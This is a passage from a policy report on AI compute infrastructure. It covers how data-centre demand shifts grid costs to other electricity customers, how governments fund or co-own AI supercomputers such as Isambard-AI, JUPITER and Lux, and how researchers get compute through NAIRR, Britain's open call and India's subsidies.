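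Virginia's 90% estimate is probably too high by now. It dates from before the AI boom, and northern Virginia has fibre, skilled workers and suppliers that would attract data centres even without a tax break. Georgia's 30% estimate is based on better data, though a state with fewer advantages might depend more on its exemption.

### How grid costs reach other customers

Utilities usually recover the cost of new lines and power plants from all their customers over decades. If a utility spends $400 million on lines for a data centre that never opens, or closes after five years, its other customers may have to pay for the lines.

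Other customers can pay more even when a data centre pays its own bill in full. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year. All of them receive the same price per kilowatt. Suppose a grid needs 100 GW and the price is $50 per kilowatt a year, so customers pay $5 billion. Data centres then add 5 GW of demand, and scarce supply pushes the price to $100. The data centres pay $0.5 billion, and the other customers' bill doubles to $10 billion for the same service.

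The US grid operator PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that growth, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Justice and Shepherd's Minnesota study cites an estimate from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, that higher prices, caused partly by data centre demand, added $9.3 billion to PJM customers' costs in 2025.

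PJM failed to secure enough capacity in its last two auctions and planned a special purchase of 6.8 GW. In September 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, objected that the plan might not charge the customers who had caused the cost. PJM then put the purchase on hold and said it would file a revised plan by October 29 (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*). In late November, Ohio's consumer advocate and other watchdogs asked FERC to stop PJM's December auction as well (Monterose, 2026, *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*).

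A special tariff for large users can prevent part of this shift. It typically requires a long contract, a deposit, a minimum monthly payment and a fee for leaving early. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff under which new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the energy they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The tariff protects other customers if a data centre is smaller than planned or closes early. It does little to lower auction prices, which fall only if demand drops or new supply arrives.

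### FERC's orders of June 2026

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) voted unanimously to order six regional grid operators, which serve about 200 million people, to defend or rewrite their rules for large electricity users. POWER's *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators* (2026) reports that the commission found the existing rules "appear to be unjust and unreasonable". The commission wanted faster studies of new connections, protection against shifting costs to other customers, rules for data centres next to power plants, and service options for users that can cut their demand.

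The orders did not change any rates. The Energy Department had proposed in October 2025 that large users pay 100% of the cost of the network upgrades they need, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). FERC instead let each of the six regions propose its own rules, and all did so in November. The table draws on Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

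| Grid operator | Main proposal on costs or supply |
| --- | --- |
| PJM | Registers large users and studies them together with new power plants; transmission owners propose cost rules separately |
| MISO (Midwest and South) | Standard cost recovery contracts, financial security and a public dashboard |
| SPP (central states) | Limits what the region pays and charges the large user the rest |
| New York | Cost allocation and security agreements, with public summaries of upgrades |
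| New England | Charges upgrades directly to the user, with an exit fee; users who want firm service must bring new power supply |
| California | Keeps local utilities in the lead and adds a temporary flexible connection |

Under SPP's limit, other customers would pay up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million per connection, whichever is less. For a one-gigawatt data centre that needs $300 million of upgrades, they would pay at most $25 million, and the data centre would pay the other $275 million over up to 40 years. New England's supply requirement does the most to address the auction problem, because it adds power along with demand.

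FERC still has to rule on the proposals, and PJM wants its new services to start on March 16, 2027. Even then, the states will decide how utilities divide transmission costs among households and businesses. Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive expect FERC's approach to fail, partly because the grid operators have a stake in the outcome, according to Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026). They see more promise in state planning that keeps data centre costs separate from what ordinary customers pay.

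### Pledges and how to check them

Some companies have promised to cover costs that their data centres create. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would pay rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. Anthropic promised in February to pay for the grid upgrades its sites need and to cover price increases that they cause. Companies that sign the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment that the Energy Department promotes, agree to protect consumers from price rises driven by large users. The utilities that have signed include American Electric Power, Dominion Energy and Exelon, according to Howland.

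Promises about grid upgrades are the easiest to check. A regulator can compare the cost of a new substation with what the data centre has paid towards it, and the public records that MISO and New York propose would let outsiders make some of these comparisons too. Promises about new generation are harder to check, because someone would have to show that the plant would not have been built without the company's money. States face the same problem when judging their tax breaks.

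A promise to cover price increases is much harder to verify. PJM or its independent market monitor would have to rerun the auction without the company's demand and compare the prices. If several companies made the same promise, their separately calculated effects would probably not add up to their combined effect, so they would need an agreed way to divide the bill. In the example above, that bill would be $5 billion, ten times what the data centres paid for their own capacity.

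At leased sites, the AI developer may not be the utility's customer. If a landlord or cloud company signs the electricity contract, a regulator can enforce it against whoever signed it but may have no way to hold the developer to its pledge.

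## How do governments buy or co-own AI supercomputers?

A tax break gives the public no say over what runs in a data centre, so governments that want one usually pay for a machine themselves. Britain bought Isambard-AI outright. The European Union and its member states share the cost of supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the US Department of Energy let the chipmaker AMD pay part of the cost of the Lux supercomputer in return for some of the computing time. The EU is also planning seven much larger "gigafactories", which private consortia would own and governments would rent time on.

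| Machine | Who pays | Who owns it | Who runs it | Who gets the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | UK government | The public, as a national facility | University of Bristol | Research projects and some startups |
| JUPITER, Jülich | EU 50%, Germany's federal government 25%, North Rhine-Westphalia 25% | EuroHPC, a joint European body | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Users whom EuroHPC and Germany choose together |
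| Lux, Oak Ridge | Department of Energy, AMD and the computer maker HPE | A federal laboratory hosts it, with AMD as co-investor | The laboratory | Half for a federal science programme, half for paying users, including AMD |
| Empire AI, Buffalo | New York State, universities and donors | A nonprofit consortium | The consortium | Member institutions |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Private consortia, with governments as customers | The consortia | The consortia | Public bodies get a guaranteed share, commercial customers the rest |

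### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build, and the UK government is also paying £75 million in running costs over five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. It has 5,280 Nvidia GPUs. In 2023 the government expected it to start work in summer 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pledges 225m to fund University of Bristol AI supercomputer build*. The full machine opened in July 2025.

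Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. If every GPU had run all year, the machine would have supplied 46 million GPU-hours, or about 46,000 per project, the equivalent of five GPUs running for a year. That is enough to adapt a model or test an idea, but far too little to train a frontier model. The 54 days of training that Meta logged for Llama 3 in 2024 took up to 21 million GPU-hours, almost half of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity.

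The government also uses the machine to support British companies. Startups backed by its £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. An award of that size is about 2% of the machine's yearly capacity, or as much as 20 average projects receive.

Isambard-AI is part of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded machines that also includes Dawn at the University of Cambridge. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million for a system that would make the Cambridge site six times more powerful. It has also promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

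### JUPITER and shared ownership

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a legal body through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. Under EU law, it buys and owns the largest ones. The EU budget covers up to half of the purchase price and up to half of the operating costs, and the host country or a group of countries covers the rest.

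The host has to commit to its share for as long as EuroHPC owns the machine. EuroHPC may transfer the machine to the host, sell it or retire it, but no earlier than five years after it passes its acceptance test. If the host takes it over, the host pays EuroHPC its remaining value. Every year the host must also submit an audit report and data on how much computing time users received.

The JUPITER supercomputer opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. EuroHPC owns all of it but paid half the cost, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025). EuroHPC allocates computing time together with the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which represents Germany's national computing centres. Researchers anywhere in Europe can apply.

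EuroHPC had bought 11 supercomputers by then. It also oversees 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, which combine computing with help for startups and total €2.6 billion in investment, according to EuroHPC JU slides. The one in Vienna is set up like JUPITER, with EuroHPC as owner and an Austrian organisation as operator.

A country that already hosts one of the larger machines must wait at least five years before competing for another. The rule spreads machines around Europe but makes it harder for one site to grow to the size of a commercial campus.

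### Lux and the supplier's half

The Department of Energy has usually bought its supercomputers with public money and had its laboratories run them. Discovery, which HPE will build at Oak Ridge with AMD chips for delivery in 2028, follows that model. When the department announced Discovery and a second machine, Lux, in October 2025, MeriTalk reported that Lux would not follow it. AMD (2025) put the combined cost of the two machines at $1 billion of public and private money.

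Lux opened in November 2026 with more than 4,000 AMD GPUs. HPE contributed $37 million in kind, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Oak Ridge's computing centre, OLCF, runs the machine for the department. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a server with eight GPUs) go to the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to speed up science with AI. The other half are for paid use. AMD will use some of these to develop and test its products and offer others to partners.

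An outside customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 servers continuously. That is too much for most university groups, so the paid half will mainly suit companies and large public bodies.

AMD gets a large working installation of its chips for testing software, laboratory staff who know how to run it, and a site to show customers. The Genesis Mission's half provides about 14 million GPU-hours a year, less than a third of Isambard-AI's capacity, although AMD's chips are newer. A TechRadar article called the supplier's additional role as a tenant "a trade-off worth watching." Scientists' demand could grow while half of the machine remains reserved for paying users.

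The partnership produced Lux quickly, opening it just over a year after its announcement, though several months later than planned. AMD originally listed Oracle's cloud business as a co-developer, but the laboratory now names only AMD as its co-investor.

In October 2025 the department announced a larger plan, also with Oracle and Nvidia, for two supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois: Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Equinox, with 10,000. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Argonne asked companies how they might help build a centre with 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia had agreed to supply the chips, but the laboratory expected at least $6 billion of private money in the first 18 months. Argonne was still looking for investors nine months after the department announced Solstice, which suggests that the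 department did not yet have the money when it made the announcement.

If private investors pay for most of the Argonne centre, it will resemble Abilene more than JUPITER. Companies could co-fund the centre or reserve capacity in it, and the government could supply the site and some of the users.

Companies also contribute to the Genesis Mission's research projects. The mission received more than 5,000 proposals in its first year and started 297 projects, for which partners provided $2.5 billion of computing and technology, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The partners probably value much of this at the prices they charge customers, so it may have cost them less than $2.5 billion to provide. Research teams usually own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it.

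### New York's Empire AI and California's CalCompute

Empire AI is a consortium of universities and research institutes in New York State. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024, and the state budget that spring included its first funding. The founders were Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the public university systems SUNY and CUNY, and the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute. The state promised up to $275 million of the total, which is more than $400 million, with the rest coming from the members and donors.

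The University at Buffalo, part of SUNY, hosts the computers. The first, Alpha, had 96 H100s and opened to researchers in autumn 2024. Member institutions share the computing time, and researchers get access through their own institution. In 2025 the state added $90 million, and the University of Rochester, the Rochester Institute of Technology and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai joined.

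Sharing one site lets each member run larger jobs than it could alone, and the members need only one set of engineers. The state pays about two thirds of the original budget, but private universities get a good part of the computing time. In return, those universities contribute money, and SUNY and CUNY researchers can use a machine that the public systems would have struggled to buy alone.

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which sets up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research. The law passed without funding for CalCompute, and this part of it takes effect only if the legislature provides the money. The plan must cover the cost of building and maintaining the cloud, how to govern it and who should have access. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027. Under the law, CalCompute would be a "fully owned and hosted" platform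 with its own expert staff, preferably housed at the University of California.

### The EU's gigafactories

A gigafactory is a privately owned data centre from which governments promise to buy computing time. The EU expects the seven gigafactories to cost about €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from EU and national budgets and at least €20 billion from private investors. The Commission had originally planned €20 billion of public support, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*.

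EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the seven sites into four medium and three large ones, each built in two phases. National governments must at least match the EU's payments.

| | Medium sites (four) | Large sites (three) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum size, phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
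| EU payment per site, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU and the participating states pay for computing time in instalments over, for example, five years, at a price agreed in advance. The consortium must raise the money to build the site and pay the running costs. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that a law passed in January 2026 allowed direct contributions to construction, but EuroHPC chose to act as a customer. The public therefore owns none of the chips and does not have to replace them, but it also gets nothing back if the site becomes valuable.

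The public share will probably be smaller than the headline suggests, because the EU will pay no more than 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. If a site cost €4.5 billion, including €3 billion of equipment, the EU could pay at most €510 million. If national governments contributed the same amount, the public share would be about €1 billion, or 23% of the total. A large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to collect its full €1 billion from the EU, which is more than the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC gives as a minimum for an entire site. All seven sites together would have to spend about €29 billion on equipment to collect the full €5 billion of EU money.

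So far the EU has committed €1 billion, for the first phase. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Eighteen countries have promised about €3 billion in total, according to a Politico report summarised in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. That more than matches the EU's money for the first phase but is €2 billion short of matching the full €5 billion. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia pledged €100 million each, exactly enough for the first phase of a medium site. The Dutch government declined because it had no room in its budget.

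Greece moved €350 million of its EU recovery money to EuroHPC in August, before anyone had submitted a Greek bid, according to InfoCom's *Γιατί η Ελλάδα βάζει 350 εκατ. ευρώ στην κούρσα των AI Gigafactories* (2026). The money can go to other EuroHPC machines if Greece doesn't win a gigafactory.

EuroHPC has not yet chosen any sites for the AI gigafactories. It opened the competition on July 30, 2026, more than six months late, with a deadline of November 12. It moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On November 5 it extended the deadline for medium sites to February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets. It then extended the deadline for large sites again, to December 30, 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de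 IA de la UE*. Independent experts will help rank the bids, and EuroHPC expects to award contracts in early 2027. The sites should start operating within 18 months of signing, according to Agence Europe.

The lack of bids in October is only weak evidence that companies aren't interested, because they often submit large tenders in the last few days before the deadline. Several groups are preparing bids. Telefónica and Banco Santander have joined the Spanish government in one, and the telecoms company Telia has joined Nokia in another, for a site spread across the Nordic and Baltic countries.

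Other companies are hesitating. Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. In early December, Handelsblatt reported that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a bid led by the builder Hochtief, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*. Potential bidders doubt that enough European companies want to rent machines to train their own models, and they note that the subsidy does not cover buildings, staff or electricity, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*.

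As with tax breaks, it is hard to tell whether public money leads to data centres that companies would not have built anyway. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms company that wants a gigafactory near Prague, is already building the data centre and will open it even if its bid fails. Public money would buy useful computing time there, but it would not be the reason the data centre was built.

### Keeping a machine running, and replacing it

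The purchase price covers only part of what a public machine costs. JUPITER had a total budget of €500 million, while the contract to buy, deliver, install and maintain it came to €273 million (EuroHPC JU, 2023). According to heise online's *Europe's first exascale supercomputer Jupiter inaugurated*, the total also covers the data centre, operations and electricity, which leaves €227 million, or 45%, for those.

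Isambard-AI's running costs average £15 million a year. Its power rating is 5 MW, according to BeBeez. Running at that level all year would cost £8.8 million in electricity at an assumed 20 pence per kilowatt-hour, leaving about £6 million for staff, repairs and software. A sharp rise in electricity prices would put pressure on the rest of the budget, unless the university had fixed its price in advance.

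The running budget also doesn't cover replacing the machine. Oak Ridge opened Titan in 2012, Summit in 2018 and Frontier in 2022, and it expects Discovery in 2028, which means a new flagship every four to six years. To replace Isambard-AI after six years at the same price, Britain would need to save £37.5 million a year, two and a half times its annual running budget. That estimate is somewhat too high, because the building could serve a second machine. Governments usually pay for each machine as a separate project, so its successor has to compete with other spending in a later budget.

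Government funding for supercomputers can be uncertain. In October 2023 the UK government chose Edinburgh as the site of a national supercomputer that would perform a billion billion calculations a second. In August 2024 a new government cancelled the £800 million project, along with £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource, saying its predecessor had never budgeted for them. The University of Edinburgh had already spent about £31 million on a building for the machine. Ministers revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. In the meantime, researchers had to keep using ARCHER2, the older national machine it was meant to replace.

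### Is public ownership worth it?

A government that owns a machine can decide who uses it, and can give time to dementia researchers who could not outbid an AI developer. It also avoids the risk of a private owner reclaiming the machine, as SpaceX could do to Anthropic with 90 days' notice. But political priorities change too. In the United States, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, has had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research money to it.

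Evidence on scientific output is limited. Bristol has published how many people use Isambard-AI and examples of their work, but these don't show what the users would have achieved with rented machines. StorageReview reported AMD's claim that researchers used Frontier to cut an analysis of plant images from 168 hours to less than a minute. AMD supplied Frontier's chips, so it has an interest in promoting such examples. Lux opened too recently to have produced results.

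Isambard-AI will cost £300 million over five years. If its GPUs are busy 80% of the time, each GPU-hour will cost about £1.62 ($2.13). That is near the bottom of the $2.10 to $2.70 an hour charged in April 2026 for one-year contracts on H100s, which are similar chips. If the GPUs were busy only half the time, the cost would rise to about $3.40 an hour, and renting would have been cheaper. These figures leave out the government's borrowing costs, which would raise them, and any value left in the building and chips after five years, which would lower them.

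Governments may also get good prices when they buy. JUPITER's €273 million contract works out at about €11,400 per GPU, including installation and maintenance. In September 2026 the median asking price for a new H100 server was about $40,600 per GPU, roughly three times as much. This suggests that large public buyers have some bargaining power, but the evidence is only one contract, which EuroHPC signed in 2023. The suppliers may have accepted a low price for the prestige of building Europe's fastest machine, and other buyers may also pay less than the asking price.

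A bigger weakness is that public machines are much smaller than the largest private ones. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 330 times as much compute as Isambard-AI provides. Even if EuroHPC fills all seven gigafactory places and the sites reach their minimum sizes, together they will have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 60% of what Epoch AI counts at Abilene alone. The gap matters most for training frontier models. Much smaller public machines can still be useful for testing models, studying how they work or running scientific simulations.

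Public machines age as fast as private ones, but researchers can often tolerate older chips. Summit was the world's leading AI machine in 2019, and the Department of Energy retired it in 2024. Frontier opened in 2022 and, according to TechRadar, has trained models with a trillion parameters. It will probably stay in use until Discovery arrives.

Public ownership has done little to reduce dependence on American chipmakers. Isambard-AI and JUPITER use Nvidia chips, and Lux uses AMD's. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for the gigafactories, and it links these letters to a trade agreement with the United States. The gigafactory tender encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase but does not require it, and the EU has yet to approve its share of the money for that phase. Hyperscalers may also become the gigafactories' largest customers,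 and the computing services they sell from there would be exempt from some of the rules meant to keep the sites under European control.

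## How do researchers get time on machines owned by others?

Most university researchers get time on large AI machines by applying to a public body, which sends the requests to reviewers and hands out hours on machines that governments or companies own. The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. Britain gives researchers time on its own supercomputer, and India pays part of the cost when researchers rent chips from private companies.

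### What NAIRR pools

NAIRR combines time on federally funded computers with computing, model access and software that companies donate. NSF launched it with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists five university systems available through the federal pilot. Together they have about 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation, roughly a quarter as many GPUs as Isambard-AI has. The largest are Vista in Texas, with 608, and DeltaAI in Illinois, with 456. NSF also allocates time on some of these machines through another programme. Researchers can request older chips too, including about 870 A100s, or unusual ones such as those made by Cerebras and Groq.

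Some companies donate resources to researchers. Microsoft and IBM have offered cloud computing, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered access to their models, and Hugging Face and Weights & Biases have offered software tools. Voltage Park, a neocloud, promised one million H100 GPU-hours, according to NSF. That is enough to run 114 GPUs for a year, and would have cost $2.1 million to $2.7 million at April 2026 contract rents.

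UIDP's *NAIRR and Beyond* (2025), a guest post by a lobbyist for a group that links universities with companies, puts industry's contributions at $80 million a year and NSF's investment at $30 million. The post doesn't make clear whether NSF's figure is also yearly. If it is, companies supply nearly three quarters of the total, based on the value they assign to their own services.

### How a request becomes machine time

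An applicant must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, usually a university or nonprofit. Citizenship matters only for a few systems. The project must involve AI, finish using its hours within 12 months and publish its results openly. For a full-size project, the process runs like this:

1. The applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, covering the scientific goal, the amount of computing needed, the support required and the team's experience.
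2. At least two reviewers assess it, in a round that takes place roughly once a month.
3. A committee matches the successful proposals to systems. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on it, and it may change the system or cut the number of hours.
4. The applicant hears the result within three months and then needs one to three weeks to get set up.
5. The team sends in progress reports and a final report.

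A team that has never used such a machine can ask for a smaller start-up allocation, which gives it up to three months on one system and takes about two weeks to approve. Teaching allocations are also available. As of 2024, requests had no fixed upper limit, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Reviewers look closely at the arithmetic in a request. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) gives examples of good and bad requests. In one good example, the team had measured that a training run took about 500 GPU-hours on an A100 and planned 200 runs, a total of 100,000 GPU-hours. It asked for 50,000 hours on Nvidia GPUs for half of the work and 25,000 hours on Intel's Gaudi accelerators for the other half, apparently because it expected the Gaudi chips to be twice as fast.

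In one bad application, the team asked for 18,000 hours on servers with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The team described experiments that each took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours but never explained how many it would run.

Some projects need no chips. A third example requests $16,000 in OpenAI credits so that a public data service can answer questions from about a million users a month. Michael and Middelkoop rate it excellent, although its monthly total is $40 too low.

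Applying is slower than renting from a cloud company, where a paying customer can start the same day if machines are available. For a group that can't afford to rent, a three-page form is little work for 75,000 hours.

### Nine hundred teams and a $35 million centre

NAIRR had connected more than 400 research teams and educators with AI resources after 18 months, and about 900 after two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF reports more than 800 research projects. These figures, like Bristol's for Isambard-AI, count users rather than results. NSF has asked for better measures, such as discoveries, patents, startups and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR.

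The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it going, and on September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

The money pays for coordination. The centre will build a national portal, support and train users, set up a forum where they can complain or suggest changes, and work with the agencies and companies that supply resources. It will also gradually take over jobs that separate pilot teams do now. NSF will review its performance after two years.

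Under the terms of the award, the centre may not buy or run the computers that researchers use for their projects, or hold competitions to choose and fund new ones. The $35 million therefore pays for staff and software, while the number of GPU-hours still depends on other budgets and on donors. Some new capacity should come from a large NSF computing facility that the Texas centre leads under a separate award. NSF also has a programme for state and regional hubs, which would bring together universities, governments, companies and charities, much as Empire AI does in New York.

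### The plan from 2023

In January 2023, a task force that Congress had set up proposed something much larger. The plan would have cost about $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing and other resources, according to MeriTalk's *AI Task Force Asks Congress for $2.6B to Stand Up R&D Hub*. The government would have spent $750 million on new resources every two years and used each set for six, so researchers would always have had some recent chips.

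| | Task force plan, 2023 | Operations centre, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | Six years | Five years |
| Coordination and support | $55–65 million a year | $7 million a year on average |
| Computing and other resources | $2.25 billion | Nothing |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million a year | No separate sum |

The plan's $2.25 billion would buy between five and six machines like Isambard-AI and cover five years of running costs for each. The task force estimated that advanced computing needs an average investment of about $53 million per 1,000 users, according to HPCwire.

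Congress never funded the plan. Since July 2023 it has been considering the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make NAIRR permanent. The latest House version passed the Science Committee 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*. A bipartisan group of senators had introduced its own version in April.

The House version, the Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), would not restore the task force's budget and authorises no particular sum. NSF would set up a permanent NAIRR only if its director judged the pilot a success, and would seek donated resources from companies, universities and nonprofits. It could also charge fees, as long as it kept a free tier and research remained the main purpose. Small businesses that have received federal funding could apply too.

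None of the AI bills that cleared the committee had reached the House floor by September 17. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill, told a conference that they could be combined into a single bill for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass the bill by the end of its term, it lapses and supporters have to start again (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*).

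### Britain's open call

Britain's AI Research Resource allocates time on public machines, so it needs no donors. In summer 2026, its *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about 17% of what the machine could supply in a year. Projects could request 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months. The maximum equals about 160 GPUs running for a year, and the minimum is slightly more than the average project could have received in Isambard-AI's first year.

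The call would support five projects if every winner took the maximum and 160 if every winner took the minimum. Applications closed on July 17, and the first projects could start on August 24.

Academics, companies and public bodies could all apply. The call focused on using AI for science, in fields such as medicine, fusion and new materials. Winners received computing time but no money. Companies had to pay a share of their project's costs, because British law limits subsidies. For a small company doing industrial research, the computing time could make up at most 70% of the project's total cost, so an award worth £700,000 required at least £300,000 of other spending.

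Each applicant had to score up to five rival proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline was automatically rejected. Since applicants could gain by marking down a rival, the organisers assigned proposals so that no one's scores affected the ranking of their own. They then sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier had priority, and a partly random draw could decide which middle-tier proposals got the remaining hours.

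Reviewers are much better at spotting very strong and very weak proposals than at ranking the ones in between, which is a reason to allocate supercomputer time by random draw. A draw also gives applicants less reason to argue over a half-point difference in scores.

The government can also pause a project to make room for urgent national needs, though it promises as much notice as possible.

### India's subsidised chips

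India subsidizes the use of privately owned machines. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, cloud companies bid to supply accelerators at fixed prices. The lowest bid for each type of chip sets the price, and other companies can join by matching it. Researchers, students, startups and public bodies apply through a government portal, and the state pays up to 40% of the cost for those who qualify.

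By late 2025, the Indian government had secured about 38,000 GPUs and other accelerators, at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. In February 2026 it said it would add another 20,000. The average covers chips of very different speeds, so it is not necessarily the price of an H100.

The number of chips on offer is also a poor measure of use, because companies can list chips that nobody rents. The best-known award went to Sarvam AI, a startup that the government chose in 2025 to build an Indian language model. It received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours, more than twice the total offered in Britain's call. An industrial project can take that much computing time from a scheme that researchers share.

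Competition between suppliers keeps prices down. But the public owns none of the chips, as with the EU's gigafactories, so the state has to keep paying for as long as it wants low prices.

### What academics have and need

Small or old surveys support the complaint that academics are short of computing power. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what computing resources they could use. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth had access to H100s, which had been on sale for about two years. Researchers with the strongest complaints may have been more likely to answer, and 50 people cannot represent every field.

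A larger survey, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, gives a different impression. Of the more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies who responded, more said they would spend a bigger budget on hiring people than on computing power. Many AI projects are small, and a researcher who trains modest models may need a good engineer more than another hundred GPUs. The answers predate the boom that followed ChatGPT, and researchers who had given up on large experiments might not have reported needing the machines for them.

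The need depends on the kind of work. This table puts awards from the three countries beside a company's training run.

| Computing time | GPU-hours | Equivalent GPUs running for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest project in Britain's 2026 call | 50,000 | 6 |
| Model NAIRR request | 75,000, on two kinds of chip | 9 |
| Largest project in Britain's 2026 call | 1.4 million | 160 |
| Everything in Britain's 2026 call | 8 million | 913 |
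| Sarvam AI's award in India | 18 million | 2,048 |
| The 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta logged | Up to 21 million | 2,400 |

The largest British project would get about 7% of the chip-hours that Meta used in those 54 days of 2024, though the comparison is rough because the chips differ. Frontier models have also grown since then. Researchers who want to study how a frontier model changes during training therefore need a developer's cooperation.

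### Relying on donated capacity

NAIRR relies on "voluntary in-kind contributions", according to NAIRR Pilot slides from 2025, so a company can stop contributing. Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud were listed as "On Pause" in both September 2025 and January 2026, with no reason given. A donor may have handed out everything it had promised, since Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre (ALCF) warns on its *NAIRR Program* page that some resources may leave the pilot once projects have claimed them. A GPU shortage is a less likely explanation, because H100 rental prices were near their lowest in autumn 2025.

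A pause does not necessarily harm a team that already has its computing hours, but it leaves the next team with fewer options. Moving software to another system also takes time.

In return, companies get visibility and the prospect of working with universities, according to UIDP. Students who learn on a company's tools may later buy them. Some partners also offer closer collaborations, called Deep Partnerships, on selected research projects with their own deadlines and terms. Every supplier has a representative on the matching committee, so a company may also see what researchers plan to do. NSF partly addresses this by letting applicants who want only government machines ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners.

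Donating computing time may cost a company much less than the stated value. In early December 2026, Nebius's spot price for an H100 was less than a third of its list price, so a cloud company that donated time on spare H100s and valued it at list price might give up less than a third of the stated amount. The donation still helps researchers who could not have afforded either price, but $80 million of donations would be a poor measure of what companies gave up.

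Supporters argue that the arrangement gets current technology to researchers quickly and cheaply. Katie Antypas, who directs NSF's office for research computing, called the partners' contributions "critical" in demonstrating what the pilot could do, according to NSF. Bruch describes a strategy of connecting the best existing systems instead of building isolated ones. CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) quotes the House bill's sponsors as saying donations let NAIRR work "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure".

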